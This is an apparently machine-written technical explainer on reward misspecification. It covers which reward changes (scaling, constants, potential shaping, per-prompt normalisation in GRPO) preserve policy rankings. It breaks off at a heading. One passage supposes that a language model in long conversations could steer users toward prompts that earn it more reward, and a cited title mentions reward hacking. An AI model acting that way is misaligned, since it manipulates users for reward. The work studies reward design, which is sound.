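# Measuring reward misspecification, and which changes to a reward function preserve the ranking of policies

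## How a reward function ranks policies, and what value adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what happens there. Designers write the reward function by hand or fit it to data about people's choices, and an algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function the agent optimises and the one that would express what people want from it. Some mismatches cause the worst behaviour to rank highest. Others are harmless, because two reward functions with very different numbers can still rank every course of behaviour in the same order.

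One common mismatch comes from confusing means with ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) introduce it in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes by watching her choices. Alice can have ice cream or vegetables, and she takes the vegetables. She may like the taste, or she may hate it and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second, but it can't tell from this choice alone which case is true.

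A terminal goal is something a person wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something she wants only for what it leads to. The two are easy to separate in chess. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that a player who cares only about winning protects the queen because that helps to win, so the right reward function gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, regardless of who still has a queen. For most tasks outside games, the right reward function is harder to write down.

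### States, policies and two reward functions

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a next state. The transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state, depend only on the current state and the action. In an example from *Specification* (Van Roy, 2025), the state is the length of a queue of customers, and the action is whether to run the service desk in a slow mode or a faster, more expensive one.

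A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history, but the policies that matter here are stationary, meaning that the current state alone determines the probability of each action. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. "Use the fast mode whenever more than ten customers are waiting" is a deterministic policy for the queue.

A reward function assigns a number to each state or, in some versions, to each state-action pair. The true reward, $r$, expresses what the designer or user wants for its own sake. The agent optimises the proxy reward, $\hat{r}$ ("r-hat"), without using $r$. Any damage a proxy does comes through the policies that rank highest under $\hat{r}$, so the two reward functions should be compared by how they rank policies. Comparing their numbers state by state can mislead.

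In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow terms from linguistics, treating rewards as syntax and the order of preference over policies as their meaning. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing when they order the policies alike, much as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. Abel and Ho also stress that rewards don't determine an order over policies until somebody decides how to combine them over time.

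Every reward function, once combined with a scoring rule, ranks the policies, but some rankings cannot be produced by any reward function. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 result by Abel and others about sorting deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For some sortings, no reward function that depends only on the latest state gives every acceptable policy a higher discounted return than every unacceptable one. Referring to a "true reward" therefore assumes that a reward function of this form can capture what people want. That assumption could be false, and everything that follows depends on it.

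### Three ways of scoring a policy

The simplest rule adds up the rewards. It suits tasks that come in episodes with an end, such as selling concert tickets, an example in Van Roy (2025), in *Objectives*: after the concert no more money comes in, so the total is finite. If an episode lasts $T$ steps and $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, the score is the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(S_t).$$

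Without an end, the sum usually runs off to infinity, and good and mediocre policies tie there.

Discounting fixes that by shrinking later rewards. The discounted return is the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(S_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. One can read $\gamma$ as impatience. Van Roy offers another reading, in which the agent has a random lifespan and survives each step with probability $\gamma$. A discount factor of 0.99 then corresponds to an average life of 100 steps.

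For some systems no particular discount factor makes sense. Van Roy mentions an internet switch that may take a hundred million actions a second, where performance matters for a very long time. The factor should be very close to one, but how close? The way out is to take the limit, which leads to the average reward, the long-run reward per step:

$$r_\pi = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r(S_0) + r(S_1) + \dots + r(S_{n-1})\right]}{n}.$$

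Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expectation when the agent follows it. Marklund and colleagues rank policies this way and write $r_*$ for the highest average reward any policy attains under the true reward.

Average reward can fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. If every game of Tetris eventually ends and gives no reward afterwards, every policy's long-run average is zero. Van Roy breaks such ties by comparing the policies' values, meaning the total reward each accumulates above or below its own long-run average.

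### An environment with three states

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a small environment. It has a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1 and a terminal goal with a large reward $M$. The agent has two actions, "move" and "stay".

In the common state, "move" takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leaves it in place. From the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal. "Stay" keeps the agent in place in either of these two states. From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state, whichever action it takes. The reward at the terminal goal is large, but the agent loses one unit of reward on the way there, and each visit is followed by another long wait in the common state.

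Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$. The agent has a real choice in two states, so there are four deterministic policies. But an agent that starts in the common state and stays there never faces the choice at the instrumental goal, so the four policies produce only three patterns of behaviour.

An agent that always moves repeats a cycle of 15 steps on average in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. Each cycle averages 17 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or 19/17 ≈ 1.118 per step. The general formula in Marklund and colleagues, $r_* = \epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$, gives the same result. An agent that stays in the common state earns 0. One that moves to the instrumental goal and stays there earns −1 per step in the long run, and no policy can do worse because −1 is the lowest reward.

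| Policy | Time in common state | Time at instrumental goal | Time at terminal goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle (always move) | 15/17 | 1/17 | 1/17 | 19/17 ≈ 1.118 |
| Stay in the common state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The choice of scoring rule can change this ranking. Under discounting, an agent in the common state gains from cycling only if $\gamma$ is above 1/20. The penalty of 1 comes one step before the reward of 20, so at $\gamma = 1/20$ the reward's discounted value at the instrumental goal is 1, which exactly offsets the penalty. With a lower $\gamma$, the agent does better to stay put. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return of cycling from the common state is about 109.68. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives a per-step value of 1.097, already close to the average reward of 1.118.

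Suppose instead that the episode ended after the terminal goal. Under the total-reward rule, the moving policy would then score 19 however long the wait, because waiting steps give zero reward. Average reward does penalize waiting, because each step in the common state means the 19 is divided by a larger number of steps.

### A score is a weighted sum

The table also shows what a policy's score consists of. Over the long run a policy spends some fraction of its time in each state, and its average reward is the sum of the state rewards with those fractions as weights:

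$$r_\pi = \sum_s f_\pi(s)\, r(s),$$

where $f_\pi(s)$ is the long-run frequency of state $s$ under policy $\pi$. For the cycling policy this is $(15/17)\cdot 0 + (1/17)\cdot(-1) + (1/17)\cdot 20 = 19/17$. Van Roy derives the general version, with frequencies for pairs of state and action, for environments where each policy settles into a single set of recurring states, so that the starting point washes out. Discounted return has the same form. Its weights count expected visits too, but later visits count for less.

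In this formula, the environment determines which combinations of frequencies a policy can achieve, and the reward function only determines how those combinations rank. In the example, no policy can spend more than 1/17 (about 5.9%) of its time at the terminal goal, and raising $M$ to a million wouldn't change that.

Policies that randomise fall in between. Suppose the agent always moves in the common state but tosses a fair coin at each step at the instrumental goal, staying on heads. It then spends two steps there on average, so a full round takes 18 steps and gives a total reward of −2 + 20 = 18, for an average reward of 1 per step. Its frequencies and its score are both weighted averages, with weight 17/18 on the cycling policy and 1/18 on the policy that stays at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues draw this as a triangle with the three rows of the table at its corners and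 every other policy inside or on an edge. A weighted average can't exceed the highest score in it, so for any reward function, true or proxy, at least one corner is optimal.

Because of these weights, a mistake in the reward can also affect policies by different amounts. Adding one unit of reward at the instrumental goal gives the cycling policy a gain of 1/17 and the policy that stays there a gain of a full unit.

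### From reward to value

Reward describes the present step, and value adds the reward the agent can expect afterwards. *Value Functions* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that mops a corridor of five cells. At every step, a spill appears in each cell with probability 0.1, and the reward is minus the number of spills on the floor. When the floor is clean, the reward is zero wherever the robot stands, but the value still depends on the robot's position. It is lowest at the two ends, where the robot may need longer to reach the next spill. The three middle cells have equal value because from any of them the robot can be at the centre one step later.

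To define value without running into infinite sums, one subtracts the best average reward from each step's reward and adds up the differences. With $d_t = r(S_t) - r_*$ as the difference at step $t$, the definition is

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma\to 1}\, \mathbb{E}_{s,\pi_*}\left[d_0 + \gamma d_1 + \gamma^2 d_2 + \dots\right].$$

$V_*(s)$ is the total reward above the average $r_*$ that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the optimal policy $\pi_*$. (Marklund and colleagues assume that there is only one optimal policy.) The discount factor makes the sum converge, and the limit then removes the discounting. Textbooks also call this quantity "bias" or "relative value".

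The 2020 review *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* describes the expected total reward as approaching a straight line over time. The slope of the line is the average reward, and the intercept is the value of the starting state. If the process ends in a state that gives no reward from then on, the slope is zero and the value is the expected total reward before the end, so the episodic rule applies again.

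Nobody needs to evaluate the infinite sum directly, because value satisfies a short equation:

$$V_* = r - r_* + P V_*.$$

Here $P$ is the transition matrix of the optimal policy, which gives the probability of going from one state to another in one step, and $PV_*$ is the expected value of the next state. The value of a state is its own reward, minus the average reward per step, plus the expected value of the next state.

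Adding the same constant to the value of every state leaves the equation true, since the constant appears once on each side. The equation therefore fixes only the differences between states' values, so one state's value can be set to zero as a reference point. *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* (2024) explains that these differences measure how much more total reward an agent collects by starting in one state rather than another.

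In the three-state example the optimal policy is the cycle, and with the common state at zero the three equations, which Marklund and colleagues write out in general form, take a few lines to solve:

- **Common state:** $0 = 0 - \tfrac{19}{17} + \tfrac{1}{15}V_*(\text{instrumental})$, so the instrumental goal has value $15 \times 19/17 = 285/17 \approx 16.765$.
- **Terminal goal:** $V_*(\text{terminal}) = 20 - \tfrac{19}{17} + 0 = 321/17 \approx 18.882$.
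- **Instrumental goal:** $V_*(\text{instrumental}) = -1 - \tfrac{19}{17} + \tfrac{321}{17} = \tfrac{285}{17}$, which agrees with the first line.

So $V_* = (0,\ 16.765,\ 18.882)$, while the true reward is $(0,\ -1,\ 20)$. The definition with the limit, taken literally, sets the constant so that the values average to zero over the cycling policy's long-run frequencies. This lowers all three values by about 2.097, to −2.097, 14.668 and 16.785, without changing the gaps between them. In the straight-line picture, an agent that starts in the common state can expect a total of about 1,115.6 after a thousand steps, and one that starts at the terminal goal can expect about 1,134.4. The difference stays at about 18.9 after that.

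The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states, yet its value lies 89% of the way from that of the common state to that of the terminal goal. Being there is unpleasant, but the terminal goal is one step away after an average wait of 15 steps.

An agent needs value to choose its next action. At the instrumental goal, moving leads to a state worth 18.882 and staying leads to one worth 16.765, with the same immediate reward, so each step of delay loses 36/17, about 2.118. But the 16.765 already includes the coming reward of 20. An agent that received value as if it were reward could be credited for that future reward at every step without ever reaching it. Marklund and colleagues use "conflation" for a proxy that mixes value into reward in this way.

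## When changing the scale or adding a constant is harmless

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to which policies it favours, and a measure of misspecification has to ignore them. One such change is the positive affine change, which multiplies every reward by a constant $c$ above zero and then adds a constant $k$. Counting in cents instead of dollars is an example, and so is paying the agent an extra dollar at every step regardless of what it does. (Marklund and colleagues build this freedom into their definition of conflation.)

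Under average reward the proof takes one line. A policy's frequencies add up to 1, so

$$\sum_s f_\pi(s)\,[c\,r(s)+k] \;=\; c\sum_s f_\pi(s)\,r(s) + k\sum_s f_\pi(s) \;=\; c\,r_\pi + k.$$

Every policy's score goes through the same change, and a policy that scored higher than another before still does afterwards. With $c=10$ and $k=3$, the three patterns of behaviour in the three-state example score 14.18, 3 and −7 instead of 1.118, 0 and −1.

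Discounting changes only the size of the constant. Since $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, a policy's discounted return changes from $J_\pi$ to $c\,J_\pi + k/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, one extra unit per step adds 100 to every policy's return. From the common state, the return for cycling rises from 109.68 to 209.68, and the return for staying rises from 0 to 100.

The factor $c$ must be positive. If it is zero, all policies tie, and if it is negative, the ranking reverses. With $c=-1$, the rewards in the example become $(0, 1, -20)$, and the agent does best by staying at the instrumental goal, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

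Both proofs work because the scores undergo a positive affine change. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) state this generally for discounted returns over an infinite horizon. They want any measure of reward quality to ignore such changes, since otherwise two equivalent reward functions could receive different ratings.

### Episodes of different length

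In a task that ends, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches an exit, and its score is the total. A 5-step path scores −5 and a 10-step path scores −10, so the robot should take the shorter one. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the robot earns +1 per step instead. The 5-step path then scores +5 and the 10-step path scores +10, and the robot would score even higher by never reaching the exit.

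Adding a constant $k$ to the reward at every step adds $kT$ to the undiscounted return of a $T$-step episode, so it can change the ranking of policies when the agent's choices affect $T$. If every episode has the same length, $kT$ is the same for every policy and the ranking is preserved. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), the constant does not change the optimal policies if all courses of behaviour from a given state have the same length. Discounting does not remove the problem when lengths differ. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of −1 per step, a 5-step path scores about −4.90 and a 10-step path about −9.56. Adding 2 to the reward at every step changes these scores to +4.90 and +9.56, so the longer path now ranks higher.

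One can also treat the end of an episode as a final state where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. The extra 2 is then added in every state except that one, so it is not a constant. Under discounting, also adding the 2 in the final state restores the original ranking of policies.

This matters when a reward is learned from people's choices between clips of behaviour. If the clips all have the same length, any constant cancels out of the comparison, so the data don't determine $k$. If an agent then trains in episodes of varying length, its behaviour will depend on the $k$ that the learning algorithm produced. *Parenting* (2019) describes a reward model that gives +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for an irreversible side effect and 0 otherwise. Suppose the safe route takes 10 steps and a shortcut through the side effect takes 6. The safe route scores 1 and the shortcut scores 0. If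 we subtract half a point per step, which fits the same comparisons equally well, the safe route scores −4 and the shortcut scores −3, so the agent would prefer the shortcut.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) discusses two remedies: forcing all episodes to the same length, and explicitly adding the final state, with its reward fixed at zero, while learning the reward. Better data would also help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons between stretches of behaviour of all lengths determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including the constant. Their proof makes the strong assumptions that data are unlimited and that people make random errors of a known form.

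### The link to utility theory

The two free constants also appear in economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she maximised the expected value of a utility function. Her preferences determine that function except for its scale and the constant added to it, so multiplying it by a positive number or adding any number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Abel and Ho apply the same argument to reward.

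Preferences between gambles determine a person's utilities, except for the choice of zero and unit. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Then B's utility must lie 70% of the way from C's to A's. She can choose any number for C and any higher number for A, but those two choices fix the rest. A change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can alter her preferences between gambles. With utilities 0, 1 and 2, the middle outcome ties with a coin toss between the other two. Cubing the utilities keeps the order the same, but the coin toss is then worth 4 and the middle outcome only 1.

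A policy is also a gamble over the courses of behaviour that may follow from it, and the return of each course serves as its utility. But utility belongs to a whole course of behaviour and reward to a single step, so the uniqueness of utilities doesn't quite carry over to rewards. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to rewards produce a positive affine change of returns. Besides rescaling, these include assigning arbitrary rewards to transitions the agent can never reach, and a restricted form of potential shaping, which changes individual rewards in a way that cancels out over the whole course.

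### Why nothing else works in the three-state example

When rewards are assigned to states and policies are ranked by average reward, changing the scale and adding a constant are the only changes that preserve the ranking in the three-state environment. A single tie between policies is enough to prove this.

Take a policy that always moves in the common state but moves on from the instrumental goal with probability only 1/20 per step. It spends 20 steps there on average. A full round lasts 15 + 20 + 1 = 36 steps and earns −20 + 20 = 0, so this policy ties exactly with staying in the common state forever. Now let a proxy give rewards $a$, $b$ and $m$ to the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. To keep the tie, it must satisfy

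$$\frac{15a + 20b + m}{36} = a, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m - a = 20\,(a-b).$$

The proxy must also rank staying in the common state above staying at the instrumental goal, so $c = a-b$ is positive. The three proxy rewards are then $a$, $a-c$ and $a+20c$. These are $c$ times the true rewards $(0,-1,20)$, plus the constant $a$.

Agreement on the deterministic policies requires much less. Any proxy $(0,-1,m)$ with $m$ above 1 ranks cycling first, staying in the common state second and staying at the instrumental goal last. With $m=21$, however, the policy that should tie with staying in the common state beats it by 1/36 per step. This error matters when training stops short of the optimum, as it usually does, because the order of the mediocre policies then matters too. It may not matter to a designer who cares only about the optimal policy.

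The argument depends on the attainable frequencies filling a triangle. A reward function divides this triangle into parallel lines of equal score, and tilting the lines even slightly reorders some pair of policies. If the agent could not stay at the instrumental goal, every visit there would lead to exactly one visit to the terminal goal, so the two frequencies would always be equal and the triangle would collapse to a line segment. Only the sum of the two rewards would then matter, and $(0, 5, 14)$ would rank all policies the same way as $(0,-1,20)$.

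### Changing only part of the reward

Scaling or adding a constant to only part of the reward can change the ranking of policies. For example, if 3 units are added only at the instrumental goal, the policy that stays there earns 2 per step and the cycling policy earns 22/17, about 1.294, so the worst policy becomes the best.

Subtracting an average from reward can change the ranking of policies if the average depends on the starting point. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study a person who judges rewards relative to the long-run average she expects. Even if her expectation rests on false beliefs about the environment, reward minus that average expresses the same preferences as reward itself, because she subtracts the same number everywhere. The average is a single number because they assume that, in the future she imagines, the starting point has no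 lasting influence. Without this assumption, the result can fail. Suppose she imagines two regions with no way between them, one averaging 5 per step and the other 1. Subtracting each region's own average gives both an average of zero, so an agent that could in fact choose between them has no reason to pick the better one.

Rescaling one term of a sum is just as risky. Designers often add up several rewards, such as one for progress and one for cost. In the example, the −1 at the instrumental goal could be the cost term and the 20 at the terminal goal the progress term. If someone records the cost in a unit one twenty-fifth the size, the rewards become $(0,-25,20)$. Cycling now earns −5/17 per step, so the agent does best to stay in the common state, even though the task has not changed.

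### A penalty for departing from a reference policy

So far the agent has maximised reward and nothing else. Training for language models usually adds a penalty. The model starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before this stage of training, and the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the form is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check for correct answers.

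The objective has a known optimum, which *EXACT* (2026) derives step by step. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constant added to the reward multiplies the exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor and cancels. A scale factor does not cancel. Reward and penalty weight enter only through the ratio $r/\lambda$, so doubling the reward has exactly the same effect as halving the penalty. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) makes this visible by dividing the whole objective by the penalty weight, which leaves the reward with the factor $1/\lambda$ and the penalty with none.

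Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, the better answer's reward is higher by 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The optimal policy then picks the better answer 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%. The order of the answers hasn't changed, but the policy has moved further from the reference, and if the reward is a flawed proxy, its flaws now have more influence. Skalse and colleagues show that rescaling the reward also changes policies trained with a bonus for randomness.

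Some trainers strengthen the reward without changing its values, by resetting the reference policy to the current one and training again. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another $e^{r/\lambda}$, so after $n$ rounds the optimum is the same as with a penalty of $\lambda/n$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that this equivalence held for scores from the learned reward model, but that the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a weaker penalty. The formula describes where optimisation ends, and two runs with the same endpoint in theory can take different routes and stop at different policies.

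### A constant for each prompt, a scale for each prompt

A language model doesn't choose its prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the ranking of policies. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the assumed probability of their choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If we add 5 to the reward for every answer to one prompt and subtract 80 from the reward for every answer to another, the predicted choices stay the same. The data therefore can't determine the constant for each prompt.

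Call that constant $g(x)$. If prompts arrive with probabilities $p(x)$, the expected reward of a policy becomes

$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,[r(x,y)+g(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \sum_x p(x)\,g(x),$$

and the last term is the same for every policy. The shift at the instrumental goal did damage because the agent could choose to spend more time there. Nobody's answer to a prompt makes that prompt more frequent. In a long conversation this protection weakens, since an answer affects what the user writes next, and a model could then steer towards prompts with a high constant.

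Using a separate scale for each prompt can change the objective. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, does this. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat the two steps separately. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, but subtracting the mean doesn't. Up to a constant factor, subtracting the mean gives the same result as comparing each answer's reward with the average of the others, which doesn't bias the updates.

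When there are only two answers, their rewards always lie one standard deviation above and below their mean, so the normalised scores are +1 and −1 whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 100. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that normalisation preserves only the sign of the difference.

If rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so it weights a small increase in $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt solved half the time and about 4.6 for one solved 5% or 95% of the time. Integrating this weight over $p$ gives $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while plain training maximises the average of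 $p$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives nearly the same objective from a more general result about such methods.

The new objective can reverse the order of two policies. Take two equally common prompts:

| Policy | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average success | Average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 1.112 |
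| B | 50% | 12% | 31% | 1.139 |

Policy A solves more problems, but GRPO's objective ranks policy B higher. A model that could solve every prompt would be optimal under both objectives. A model that can't has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, and the weights on the prompts determine which trade-off is best.

To measure the shift in weight in practice, Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to 215,608 maths problems with known success rates for one language model. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would get 13.9% of the total training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated run with groups of eight, a common size, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The division had less effect there because eight answers to such a problem are often all right or all wrong, and the group then adds nothing to the training signal.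 The simulation gave each problem its own one-parameter policy, so it left out the effect that learning one problem has on others in a real language model.

The evidence from real models is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a learned reward model did the scoring. Its explanation is that such rewards are noisy, and the division amplifies the noise when a group's rewards are close together. On maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect in a one-billion-parameter model on school maths, with gaps no larger than those between two random seeds. But those runs lasted only 80 steps, and every variant was still changing when they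 ended. The division changes the objective, but its effect on the trained model seems to depend mostly on the rewards.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that, among groups with both right and wrong answers, subtracting the mean underrates correct answers to hard prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not remove it.

When several rewards are summed, GRPO's division also brings back the problem of units, because the largest term can dominate the standard deviation of the sum. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), the variance of one of three rewards makes up about 91% of the quantity that sets the divisor, although this reward has little correlation with the other two. *MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) normalise each reward separately before adding them, so changing the units of one term makes no difference. *MO-GRPO* proves this for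 positive affine changes. However, if a designer made a term large because it mattered more, normalising it removes that emphasis too, and the designer has to restore it with an explicit weight.

### Same ranking, slower learning

An unchanged ranking means the best policy is still the best, but it doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that policy in reasonable time. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks. The tasks never end, so adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. They trained four standard algorithms on each task, subtracted the 100 again before scoring, and measured how much of the original gain over random behaviour was left.

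Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. Some drops were small, but many were severe. In the task of making a humanoid robot run, with a reset after each fall, three of the four algorithms ended up worse than random behaviour.

Adding a large constant to the reward can cause trouble for algorithms that estimate value with a neural network. At $\gamma=0.99$, an extra 100 per step adds 10,000 to the discounted value of every state. In the three-state example, the discounted values under the cycling policy would rise from about 109.7, 126.3 and 128.6 to 10,109.7, 10,126.3 and 10,128.6. Only the differences between values matter for choosing an action, and these are all less than 19. A network that is off by half a percent on the larger values makes errors of about 50, which is more than twice the largest difference.

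*Reward Centering* (2024) proposes subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. This removes most of the large component that the values share, and the benefit grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Wan and colleagues found that with centring, the added 100 no longer did harm. Some policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, normalise all of an agent's returns with one mean and one standard deviation. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that a positive affine change of all rewards then leaves each update unchanged. Such a change also leaves GRPO's normalised scores unchanged if it is the same for every prompt, because each group's mean and standard deviation change along with its rewards. Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each group affects only how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

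## The full set of changes that preserve the ranking

In the three-state example, only changing the scale and adding a constant preserved the ranking, but that result assumed that each reward depends only on the state. A reward can also depend on the whole transition, so that an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$ receives $R(s,a,s')$. This allows two more kinds of change that preserve the ranking. One adds rewards that cancel over time, and the other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action.

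### Payments that cancel

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ that assigns each state a number, its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. If the potential rises towards a distant goal, it can reward a learning agent for progress before the agent reaches that goal.

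Over $n$ steps, the added payments come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\gamma^{n-1}\Phi(s_{n-1})] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the task never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero, and the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with a force field in physics where the energy needed to travel between two points doesn't depend on the route.

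Adding a constant $k$ to every reward is the special case in which every state has potential $-k/(1-\gamma)$. The shaping term is then $(\gamma-1)\Phi = k$ at every step, and the return rises by $k/(1-\gamma)$, as before. Under average reward, the shaping term is $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Its total over $n$ steps is $\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$, which divided by $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, so every policy keeps its average reward. A constant potential makes this shaping term zero, so adding a constant to every reward is a separate change here.

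Suppose a designer wants to encourage the agent to visit the instrumental goal in the three-state example. A plain bonus of 10 there changes the rewards to $(0, 9, 20)$, and an agent that stays at that goal now earns 9 per step. A potential of 10 at that goal and zero elsewhere adds 10 to the reward when the agent arrives from the common state, adds nothing while it stays, and subtracts 10 when it leaves for the terminal goal. A full cycle still earns 10 − 1 − 10 + 20 = 19.

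| Policy | True reward | Plain bonus of 10 | Potential of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 1.118 | 1.706 | 1.118 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 9 | −1 |

An agent that arrives and never leaves keeps its 10, but a one-time reward has no effect on a long-run average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has no net gain from staying forever. It receives 9.9 on arrival and then loses 0.1 on every step it stays, for a discounted total loss of exactly 9.9. A proxy that counts the value of the instrumental goal as reward acts like the plain bonus, because it never subtracts anything when the agent leaves.

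### Episodes that end

In an episode of $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't shrink to zero, and it can differ between policies. Suppose there is no discounting, and a robot earns 1 for leaving by exit A and 0 for leaving by exit B. If exit B has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, leaving by B scores 5 and leaving by A scores 1, so the robot prefers the wrong exit.

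Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero in every terminal state. If the agent instead remained in the final state forever, shaping would subtract $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s_T)$ from its reward at each step, and these subtractions would cancel the leftover term exactly. Training usually stops when the episode ends, so they never happen. Adding a constant to the reward can change the ranking when episodes differ in length because it is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential, which isn't zero at the end.

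### Moving reward between outcomes

The second kind of change, next-state redistribution (the papers call it "$S'$-redistribution"), applies when an action can randomly lead to several next states. The designer may raise the reward for reaching one and lower it for another, as long as the expected reward for taking that action in the current state stays the same.

In the common state, "move" succeeds with probability 1/15 and fails with probability 14/15. Suppose the agent receives 14 extra when it succeeds and loses 1 when it fails. The expected change is

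$$\tfrac{1}{15}\cdot 14 - \tfrac{14}{15}\cdot 1 = 0,$$

so every policy keeps its score. Individual runs do change. An agent that gets through at the first attempt gains 14, and one that fails thirty times first loses 16 overall. A designer who cared about the spread of outcomes as well as their average would not call this change harmless.

Redistribution also includes changes to the rewards for transitions that can't happen. No action leads directly from the common state to the terminal goal, so a reward of a million for that transition wouldn't change any policy's score.

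### The theorem

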